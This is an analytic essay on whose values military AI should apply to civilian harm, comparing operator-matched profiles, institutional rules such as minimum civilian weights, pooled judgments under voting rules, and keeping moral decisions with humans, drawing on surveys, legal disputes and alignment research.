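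Accepting extra risk to protect civilians is different because the law often leaves the choice open. For the squad under fire from a house, both the assault on foot (one wounded soldier expected) and the mortars (three wounded villagers expected) were lawful, so a filter based on the law removes neither. The table shows how often machines matched to two operators would go in on foot, with β at 1, under increasingly strict institutional rules.

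| Institutional rule | Operator who counts a villager the same as a soldier | Operator who counts a villager as a fifth of a soldier |
|---|---|---|
| The law only | 88% | 40% |
| No profile may count a villager as less than half a soldier | 88% | 62% |
| No mortars against occupied houses | 100% | 100% |

The law alone leaves the whole difference between the operators in place. The minimum weight in the second row cuts it roughly in half. The same minimum would remove the difference in a machine that always takes the option with the highest value, because the assault then scores −1 for both operators and the mortars score −1.5 or worse. The ban on mortars also removes the difference, but it would force the squad into the house even if it would probably lose ten soldiers, unless the rules allowed it to withdraw.

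Under this compromise, the people who write the rules therefore decide how much the operator's ethics matters. A minimum weight is probably the better tool for the house, since it limits the most callous profiles without dictating every decision. But it would require an armed force to state in writing how much a villager's injury counts relative to a soldier's. Walzer's principle requires soldiers to accept risks for the sake of civilians but does not include a ratio, and an institution might be very reluctant to specify one.

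Even so, "rules first" looks like a clear improvement on an unrestricted operator profile. It makes the bans binding, which weights alone cannot do, and uses the operator's judgment only where competent people may lawfully disagree. Its weakness is that it assumes an institution with settled rules and the authority to impose them.

### When the institution changes its mind

Institutions revise their standards, sometimes abruptly. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on AI strategy. A subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" ordered the department to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The laws of war stayed the same, but the memorandum ruled out any further limits a supplier might have put in its contract.

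A mistake in a uniform standard affects every machine in the force. If headquarters sets a bad threshold, they all apply it from the next update, whereas one officer's callous profile makes only one machine behave callously. But headquarters can also correct a mistake everywhere at once, and outsiders can argue about a written rule more easily than about thousands of private profiles. On balance, this probably favours the institution, provided outsiders can see the rule and somebody has the power to change it.

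### Who may set the limits

When Hegseth issued the memorandum, the Pentagon was already disputing such a clause with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the military used the model.

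In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it, and gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

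Anthropic gave several reasons for its refusal, and they differ in strength. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer is well placed to know this, though an armed force could run its own tests. Anthropic also said that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. That may be true, but filling gaps in the law is normally a task for legislators. Finally, it said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. That is a good reason for a company to turn down a contract, but a much weaker reason for it to govern how a military behaves.

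The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" is sufficient only if the law settles the important questions, and it leaves open some of the hardest ones about civilian harm. The argument for the Pentagon's position is that the officials accountable for the conduct of a war should decide those questions. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

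Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process, but that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the same two judges had focused on the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May,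 and that one of them called the technology "a fundamental black box".

Both courts were deciding whether the government could lawfully blacklist a supplier, so neither ruling settles what limits a military AI should have. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy a model with the company's limits. GhostPlay would give the manufacturer a formal role in ranking a weapon's values, while the Pentagon wants its suppliers to have no veto. Engineers can build the same filter under either arrangement, with different entries on the list.

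On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, and on 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Congress may also act. A defence spending bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under such a law, the Pentagon could still look for a supplier that accepts its terms.

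## The case for pooling many people's judgments

An institution's standard may depend on one person almost as much as an operator profile does when one minister's memorandum can change the terms for a whole force. Supporters of pooling would build the standard from many people's judgments, so that no one person's outlook, callous or scrupulous, decides how a machine treats civilians.

One reason to pool people's judgments is accuracy. Conitzer (2023), a computer scientist, suggests that an AI built on pooled judgments might judge better than any individual, because voting filters out individual errors. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each judge has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the judges err independently, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101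 about 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to decide well.

Condorcet's result assumes that the question has a correct answer, as the question of whether there are villagers in a house does. There may be no correct answer to how many wounded villagers would justify sparing one soldier, and the case for pooling judgments on that kind of question has to rest on fairness. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that input from a broader group would make an AI fairer and more widely accepted.

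### Averages, votes and whole distributions

Suppose ten operators face the choice at the house between an assault on foot, which would wound one soldier, and mortars, which would wound three villagers. Seven operators give a villager's injury a fifth of the weight of a soldier's, and three weigh the two equally. If each operator picks the option they value most, the seven use mortars and the three go in on foot.

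| Pooling rule | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Average the weights | Counts a villager as 0.44 of a soldier and always goes in on foot |
| Majority vote | Always uses mortars |
| Keep the whole distribution and draw from it | Goes in on foot 30% of the time and uses mortars 70% of the time |

The average favours the three because their weights lie so far from everyone else's. For the same reason, averaging dilutes extreme views without cancelling them, and it rewards exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an AI's answer out of 10. Two give it a 6, and the third honestly thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way. But the median weight among the ten operators is 0.2, so using the median would protect the machine from exaggeration by ignoring the three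 altogether.

Majority voting ignores people who are outnumbered, which matters most when they are the ones at risk. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 paper on labelling hate speech, cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters. A villager would be in that position if most of the other raters were soldiers.

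Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested several pooling rules. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers, trained seven models on the ratings, and measured how far toxicity fell. It fell by 0.242 on their scale when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 with majority voting, and 0.146 when they used only the first rater's answer. It fell by just 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings, probably in large part because raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers and this rule discarded them all. The majority voting result is a bigger problem for supporters of pooling, because with about three raters per answer, a vote did hardly better than one person's rating.

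*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a record of people's differences does not determine what a system should do with them, so a machine that keeps every view must still decide how to act. A random draw gives the three operators influence in proportion to their numbers, but makes a villager's safety depend on luck. The record may also be least accurate for the minority. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that methods for modelling each rater separately work better for people with popular opinions.

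Another option is to serve different groups differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that guaranteeing good results for a whole population does not guarantee them for each group within it. In a test with coffee ratings, the best single policy for the worst-served group was 1.28 times as good for its members as the result of ordinary pooling. A method that took groups into account cut the ratio to 1.08. Serving groups differently works for coffee because each group can have its own, but soldiers and villagers have to live with the same decision about the mortars.

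### One set of ballots, three winners

Pooling is already common in AI. To train chatbots, developers often ask many people which of two outputs they prefer and fit a single reward function to all the answers. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who do this are choosing a voting rule without saying so, and that they should choose it openly, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

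The choice of rule can settle the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options. Here the options are to assault the house, use mortars or withdraw:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Assault | Mortars | Withdraw |
| 4 | Assault | Withdraw | Mortars |
| 9 | Mortars | Withdraw | Assault |
| 4 | Withdraw | Assault | Mortars |
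| 2 | Withdraw | Mortars | Assault |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and withdrawal wins with 25 points to 24 for mortars and 20 for the assault. Instant runoff eliminates withdrawal, which has the fewest first places, and the assault then beats mortars by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The assault beats mortars, mortars beat withdrawal, and withdrawal beats the assault, so the majorities form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest result, the assault's one-vote win over mortars, and mortars win.

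No rule for combining people's rankings removes the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out some modest requirements for a rule that ranks three or more options. It should handle any set of ballots, produce a consistent ranking and respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these requirements. Following a single operator is consistent in the same way, but that consistency doesn't show that the operator is right.

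Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that standard chatbot training behaves like a Borda count under ideal conditions. It therefore favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, but it records only which option people prefer, not how strongly. If each person makes one comparison, an indifferent population and one split evenly between fierce opponents both produce a 50–50 result. Asking each person for two comparisons can separate these cases, under some assumptions about how people choose, and the extra question seems worthwhile when the options include weapons such as mortars.

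### The REV model

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, applied pooling to military choices. Their relative ethical violation (REV) model compares two courses of action by the principles each would violate. The total for course *A* is:

$$V_A=\sum_{j=1}^{4}w_jv_{Aj}$$

Here *v* measures how much the course violates principle *j*, and *w* is the weight of that principle. The model recommends the course with the lower total. The four principles are to avoid harming civilians, to use force only when necessary, to keep damage proportionate, and to inflict no harm for a lost cause.

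The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each pair of principles, and based them on real events:

| Historical basis | One course, and what it violates | The other course, and what it violates |
|---|---|---|
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | End the blockade: civilian protection | Continue it: necessity |
| Dispute over Kashmir | Ground assault: civilian protection | Air strike: proportionality |
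| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian protection | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military rescue: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

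In the Kashmir scenario, Purple's troops have occupied a village in territory that Green controls, and they won't let the inhabitants leave. Both countries have nuclear weapons. A ground attack by Green would cause about 700 civilian and 65 combatant casualties. Bombing the base that supplies the occupiers would cause 5,000 combatant casualties but no civilian ones, because Purple has evacuated the civilians there. Purple would probably see the bombing as a dangerous escalation. Participants could rate either option as clearly or somewhat preferable, or choose neither.

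The survey had 141 respondents: 51 with military expertise, 35 with expertise in the humanities or related work, and 55 with neither. Reed and colleagues fitted the weights to the 86 experts' answers and used the others' answers only for comparison. The best weights were 1.00 for protecting civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success. With these weights, the model recommends the right-hand course in every row of the table.

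To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the experts in half and compared everybody else's answers with those of one half. Their statistic is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the last column below converts it into a percentage of matching answers.

| Who or what answered | Agreement with experts | Matching answers |
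|---|---|---|
| REV model, fitted weights | −0.0650 | 47% |
| Military experts | −0.2455 | 38% |
| Non-experts | −0.2589 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.2603 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.2727 | 36% |
| REV model, civilian protection only | −0.3783 | 31% |
| REV model, equal weights | −0.6438 | 18% |

Reed and colleagues conclude that the model replicates experts' ethical trade-offs and agrees with experts better than the experts agree with each other. The second claim is true but unimpressive, because any rule that follows the most popular answer will do the same, whether or not that answer is wise. If 47% of experts prefer one course, 35% prefer the other and 18% choose neither, such a rule matches 47% of them, while two experts picked at random match only about 38% of the time.

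The exact values of the weights also matter less than they appear to. Each course of action violates one principle, so if every violation counts as 1, any four weights ranked in the same order give the same six recommendations. Equal weights always produce a tie, which scores badly because few experts answered "neither". The researchers also tuned and tested the model on the same six scenarios, so its performance on new ones is unknown. The survey does show that the experts had little consensus, since they agreed with one another barely more often than random answers agreed with them.

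### Who is in the pool

Before anyone can pool views, according to Baum (2020), designers must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The first decision alone can reverse a result. Surveys put agreement that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect at 47% among soldiers and 97% among officers. Taking both figures at face value, if officers make up a share *p* of the pool, the proportion who agree is:

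$$0.97p+0.47(1-p)=0.47+0.5p$$

Agreement passes 50% once *p* exceeds 6%. In a pool of 100 people, five officers bring agreement to 49.5% and seven bring it to 50.5%. Replacing two soldiers with two officers would therefore change whether a machine using majority rule treats dignity for noncombatants as part of its standard, though the opinions in the pool would be nearly the same, whereas an average would move by only one percentage point.

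The 53% of soldiers who did not agree include those who gave a neutral answer. If 20 of those 53 percentage points were neutral, supporters would outnumber opponents by 47 to 33, and a vote that excluded neutral answers would pass even without counting any officers. Designers have to decide how to handle such details, and each choice lets them influence the result. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could even try to change the make-up of society through fertility policy or genocide.

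### Errors that everyone shares

Enlarging the pool helps only with errors that differ from person to person. Assume for the sake of argument that there is a correct weight for a villager, that a group's judgments miss it by a shared bias *b*, and that individuals vary independently around the group's view with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average of *n* judgments is:

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

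If the correct weight is 1, the group's typical view is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.4, one person's typical error is 0.5. Averaging 100 people reduces it to about 0.3, and averaging a million barely reduces it further. Voting can even make a shared bias worse. If each judge independently has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Soldiers have many reasons to make the same mistakes, since they share training, danger and often grief for the same friends. They may also share information. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* shows that this undermines Condorcet's optimism, because adding jurors cannot correct misleading evidence that they all rely on. If a briefing wrongly reports that the house is empty, a thousand soldiers who trust it will approve the mortars.

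### Adding the civilians

A pool of soldiers, officers and academics also leaves out the villagers. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that a majority's acceptance of a technology does not make its risks ethically acceptable, because it also matters who bears them and who has the power to accept them. A defender of pooling can answer that the fault lies in who was included, and that designers should add the people at risk. Conitzer and colleagues likewise would ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI affects, and where that is impossible they suggest a representative sample or elected representatives.

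Researchers can reach many people who live with war. The ICRC's *People on War* (2016) surveyed about 17,000 people in 16 countries, including on attacking enemy combatants in populated villages or towns, knowing that many civilians would die. In countries affected by armed conflict, 78% called this wrong, compared with 50% in Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Adding affected people could therefore shift a standard considerably, but it would not make every answer more humane. People in the conflict-affected countries were also more likely to accept torturing a captured fighter for information, so the ban on torture has to stay outside the vote.

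The practical obstacles are serious. The pollsters could not work inside Syria, so they questioned Syrians in Lebanon, who had already escaped much of the danger. An army often doesn't know which villages it will fight in until shortly before it arrives. People living under an armed group may not dare to answer honestly, and children need somebody to speak for them. Commanders would also object, with some reason, to giving enemy sympathisers a say in how the army's weapons behave.

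Even with perfect access, designers would have to decide how much each person's view counts. If everyone counts once, a village of 500 outvotes a squad of nine, and the villagers have good reason to want the soldiers to take the risk. If soldiers and villagers each get half the say, someone has to justify that split. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats who may pick the pooling rule as a separate question from what people prefer or how well a machine applies the rule. In practice, the armed force would probably have that authority. It could still survey affected civilians for a more limited purpose, such as setting the minimum weight that any operator profile must give a villager. It could then publish their answers and its reasons for departing from them.

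## The case for keeping the moral judgment with the person

Operator profiles, institutional rules and pooled judgments are all ways to set what a machine values when it makes a moral decision. Some researchers and officers object that machines should not make such decisions at all, so there is no need to ask whose values a machine should learn. They think a person should decide each time whom to attack or whom to treat first, and should answer for the choice. An AI can still count the casualties and estimate who is likely to survive.

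Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) give a precise version of this position in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They call a decision moral if it affects human values, such as physical safety or privacy. People have "meaningful human control" when they make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the target its crew selected. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship is harder to classify. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that whether the mine is making a moral decision depends on whether it has any freedom in interpreting its orders.

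An AI with an operator profile has a good deal of that freedom. After the roadside bomb, for example, the AI chose which soldier to treat first, not the medic whose profile it used. However, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, takes a looser view. It allows that people can have meaningful control without taking part in each decision, if they instructed the machine beforehand and it acts in line with their values and the rules. An AI with an accurate profile might meet those conditions.

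The ambiguity matters because "meaningful human control" is also a diplomatic slogan. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states in November to act now to preserve it. Days later, a UN conference ended without a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

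### A copied preference is not a judgment

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) describes a condition for moral responsibility called guidance control. People have it when they can reason through an action beforehand, change course for ethical reasons, and reach the decision by their own thinking. An operator who answered some probes before deployment does none of this when the AI acts.

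Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, though a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. A learner could perhaps have predicted their restraint, but only if someone had included the age of an enemy scout among its features. People sometimes notice considerations that nobody gave the learner. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point with a model from moral psychology that separates noticing what matters in a situation from judging it.

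*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes the quality of a system's work from its fidelity to a particular person's judgment. Even a system with perfect fidelity would only predict what that person would decide. That wouldn't give it the authority to decide for them, just as a husband who knows exactly how his wife will vote can't cast her ballot.

People do make binding decisions in advance, though. A patient can write down which treatments to withhold if they become unconscious, and a doctor who follows the document respects that decision. But the patient knows what they are deciding, and decides about their own body. A medic who answers questions about invented casualties has decided nothing about real ones, but would come much closer to deciding if they studied the resulting profile, saw whom it would leave until last and then approved it. So this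 objection counts heavily against profiles that engineers infer from a few answers, and less against priorities that an operator deliberately sets.

### Losing the skill

Ringquist and Thompson (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders who keep deferring to AI will become worse at moral judgment, even if the AI's answers are better than their own. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They start from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and choose well. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practising them, as when someone becomes brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring is also a habit, and a tempting one when the machine is quick and usually right. An officer with this habit may still have to make a moral decision when the AI is unavailable.

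The argument is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements of officers' judgment before and after they rely on AI. The nearest evidence is in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), which recounts that British naval radar operators missed more signals as their watches went on. That shows how quickly people stop concentrating when they only monitor a machine, which is different from losing moral skill over a career.

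The argument also raises a problem for keeping a person in charge. Ringquist and Thompson write about systems that advise commanders, who still make the final decision. An officer who approves every recommendation gets hardly any more practice than one who delegates the decision entirely. Advice can also influence the decision. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of 62 cadets changed a judgment about soldiers' and civilians' lives after an adviser's recommendation. An AI matched to its operator may be especially easy to defer to, because it will usually recommend what the operator was inclined to do anyway.

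Supporters of matching have their own reason to worry about lost skill. The first profile would come from a medic with years of practice. If the AI then took over the hard decisions, a profile taken five years later would come from someone who had made very few.

Training could limit the loss of skill. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to practise planning both with and without AI, and they accept that routinely ignoring useful tools can show a lack of prudence. Many officers rarely face a life-or-death choice outside an exercise. If exercises can maintain moral judgment, the loss of skill is a reason to spend more on training rather than to forbid delegation. Researchers could test whether exercises can do this.

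### Who answers for a permissive profile

In the earlier example, a squad is under fire from a house. Its AI is matched to the values of an operator who gives a villager's injury one-fifth the weight of a soldier's. The AI lawfully calls in mortars, which wound three villagers. Nothing malfunctioned, and the operator would have done the same.

Kuennen describes a 2022 workshop in Texas where students, academics and air force personnel discussed a similar case, in which a targeting tool had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths. They spent half an hour debating whether to blame the analyst who used the tool, its developers, the leaders who adopted it or the operator who acted on its output. Then a young officer answered, as if it were obvious, "The commander." Kuennen agrees, partly because commanders hold their authority on behalf of the state and partly because someone with power over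 the system has to accept responsibility for it.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler divides responsibility according to authority. The second column below shows that division, and the third shows the defence each party could offer after the mortars.

| Party | Responsible for | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Judging the situation and using the system properly | I answered some questions months ago and never saw the house |
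| Developer | Foreseeable limitations and biases in the design | The AI matched its operator, as the contract required |
| Commander | Authorising the system's use | The profile broke no rule |
| State | The laws and institutions that govern the system | The strike was lawful |

All four defences could be true. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act as copies of particular people, warns that providers, deployers and users may each blame the others.

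The operator has the best defence against blame. Devitt holds that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. An operator whose AI acts unsupervised, as DARPA's programme intends, may meet none of these conditions. Yet the operator is easy to blame, because the callous preference is recorded under their name. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

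Devitt's example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The test driver had been looking at a phone. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before, and had turned down safety settings that it considered too sensitive. The driver took the blame, and Uber faced no criminal charge.

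An operator with a permissive profile is in a better moral position than that driver, because the operator neglected nothing. Punishing operators for honest answers would also teach later operators to give respectable answers instead, which would make their profiles worthless. The armed force has much less of an excuse, because it knew the operator's view before it sent the machine out and could have required the machine to give villagers a minimum weight.

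Filler argues that AI creates no responsibility gap by itself, and that any gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. Filler compares this to a navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. An armed force could apply this rule by requiring a named commander to sign every profile after seeing how it would decide a set of test cases. That commander would then answer for the mortars, but the signature would not mean that anyone had weighed the three villagers against the soldier.

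A signature also wouldn't guarantee that people feel responsible. In the 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues asked experienced ambulance nurses to share triage decisions with an AI in a simulated pandemic, sending each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The nurses felt in control when the consequences appeared quickly, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. The study was exploratory and relied on interviews, but it suggests that operators may feel less responsible for what their profiles lead to, since months may pass between an operator's answers and the first casualty.

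### Too fast or too many

Sometimes a person cannot decide each case. Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons why armed forces want autonomous machines: an enemy may jam the radio link, an attack may come too fast for a human response, and there may be more robots than people to direct them. If a person had to make a fresh judgment about each hypersonic missile, there would be no time to defend against it. Filler answers that commanders exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide what the system may attack, where and for how long.

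In other cases, armed forces choose the speed themselves. Ringquist and Thompson mention a 2025 goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or dismiss targets. Six people could keep up if they spent 20 seconds on each target, a figure reported for Israel's AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, but it would take 167 people to spend ten minutes on each. A force that employs only six has chosen to give each target about 20 seconds of thought, and can't blame the pace of war for that choice.

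Mass casualties fall somewhere in between. If one medic takes a minute to assess each of 40 wounded people, the last waits about 40 minutes. An AI could rank all 40 almost at once, but that saves lives only if somebody is free to treat them. Large numbers of casualties also don't always rule out human judgment, as the hospital in Las Vegas showed.

### The cost of abstaining

Refusing to use AI can also kill people. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option for a slower or less discriminating human process "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention", but accepts avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe. Filler calls this a form of "dirty hands", philosophers' term for situations in which every choice leaves a leader with something to answer for.

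This is a serious objection to rejecting AI, but a weaker one to refusing to delegate moral judgment to it. Devitt cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, in which the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, identified four ways AI could help: warning that civilians have entered the area, detecting that an estimate of civilian harm is out of date, noticing that troops have confused one vehicle with another, and recognising protected symbols such as a red cross. In each case the AI gives a person better information, and the person can still decide.

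Delegation becomes more attractive when the facts change after the last human decision. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building while a missile is on its way there. If the missile could detect the child and abort, few people would want it to wait for permission. One could therefore allow machines to call off attacks but not to start them. That would conflict with van Diggelen's strict definition, which counts refraining as a moral decision too, but it seems a sensible exception. It would not help with triage, where withholding treatment from a patient may kill them.

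Filler also limits the objection by arguing that the duty to use better tools applies only once there is good evidence that they are better. A commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it, and a simpler machine may be ethically preferable to a more capable one that nobody understands.

### Human judgment varies

Keeping the decision with a person also brings back the problem that institutional rules were meant to solve. The villager's safety again depends on which lieutenant is on duty, and on whether that lieutenant has slept. Suppose many operators each judge the same case several times. The variance of their answers, a measure of how widely they spread, has two parts:

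$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$$

Human decisions vary because operators differ from one another and because each operator is inconsistent. An AI matched to each operator keeps the differences between operators but can remove most of the inconsistency, and a single institutional standard can remove both.

Less variation is not always better. Filler points out that a machine can apply a rule reliably where the rule no longer makes sense. Some apparent inconsistency may also come from a medic noticing something the researchers did not record. But fear, anger and exhaustion cause variation that nobody would defend, and a supporter of human judgment has to accept some of it. Rules can reduce the damage by binding the person just as they would bind the machine.

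### What evidence could decide

Researchers could compare these arrangements by randomly assigning medics to work alone, to receive an AI's advice, or to hand decisions to an AI with their profile, and giving every group the same simulated casualties. They should measure preventable deaths, breaches of the duty to treat by medical need, and how often people corrected the AI's mistakes. A test without AI some months later would show whether the medics had lost skill. Researchers could also use Devitt's interview questions, such as at which points people felt free to apply their own considerations.

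There is little experimental evidence on this question so far. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved a structured handover of decisions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reports triage experiments suggesting that AI preserves people's engagement and ethical compliance better when it gives advice or handles specific delegated tasks than when it performs triage autonomously. These results favour keeping people involved, but they don't settle how to handle other emergencies, such as incoming missiles.

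Better data would do much to settle the arguments about skill and the harm done by abstaining, but not whether a copied preference can stand in for a judgment. Filler reports the view that being killed by an algorithm is an indignity even when the decision is correct, and the reply that saving more lives may outweigh that indignity. People who hold the first view should say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision human. Someone who would accept one more death in 10,000 casualties might well refuse one more in 20.

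## What soldiers and Marines said about noncombatants

The choice between these arrangements matters largely because the people who operate military machines seem to disagree about how to treat civilians. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and about two in five would have allowed torture to save a comrade.

### The 2006 survey

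Ethics was added to a survey about stress. The US Army had been sending teams to Iraq to study its troops' mental health, and the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) is the fourth team's report. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), an Army news release, describes a team of three under Colonel Carl Castro, the chief of military psychiatry at the Army's main research institute. They surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. The fieldwork ran from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's report to Congress, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008).

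No earlier team had surveyed Marines or asked about ethics. General George Casey, who then commanded the multinational force in Iraq, requested the ethics questions so that the military could improve its training. By then the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib had made the conduct of American troops a public issue.

The team and other military experts wrote the questions themselves. According to the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), which reports on the following year's survey, five statements dealt with attitudes to insurgents and noncombatants, and six with reporting a comrade's misconduct. Troops answered both sets on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Another five questions covered how often certain kinds of misconduct had happened, from never to five or more times, and the last five covered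 ethics training.

### What the troops thought

Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, listed the proportion of troops who agreed with each of the five attitude statements and with one of the statements about reporting:

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
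| Allow torture if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Allow torture to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

The troops disagreed far more within each service than between the two. On dignity and respect, soldiers and Marines were nine percentage points apart, but neither service came close to a consensus. If agreement counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the gap between the services accounts for less than 1% of the variation among the 1,767 people. Knowing only that an operator is a Marine therefore reveals very little about that operator's view. This supports one premise of the case for operator profiles, that a developer has to measure an individual operator's values to know them, but it does not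 show that the AI should follow those values.

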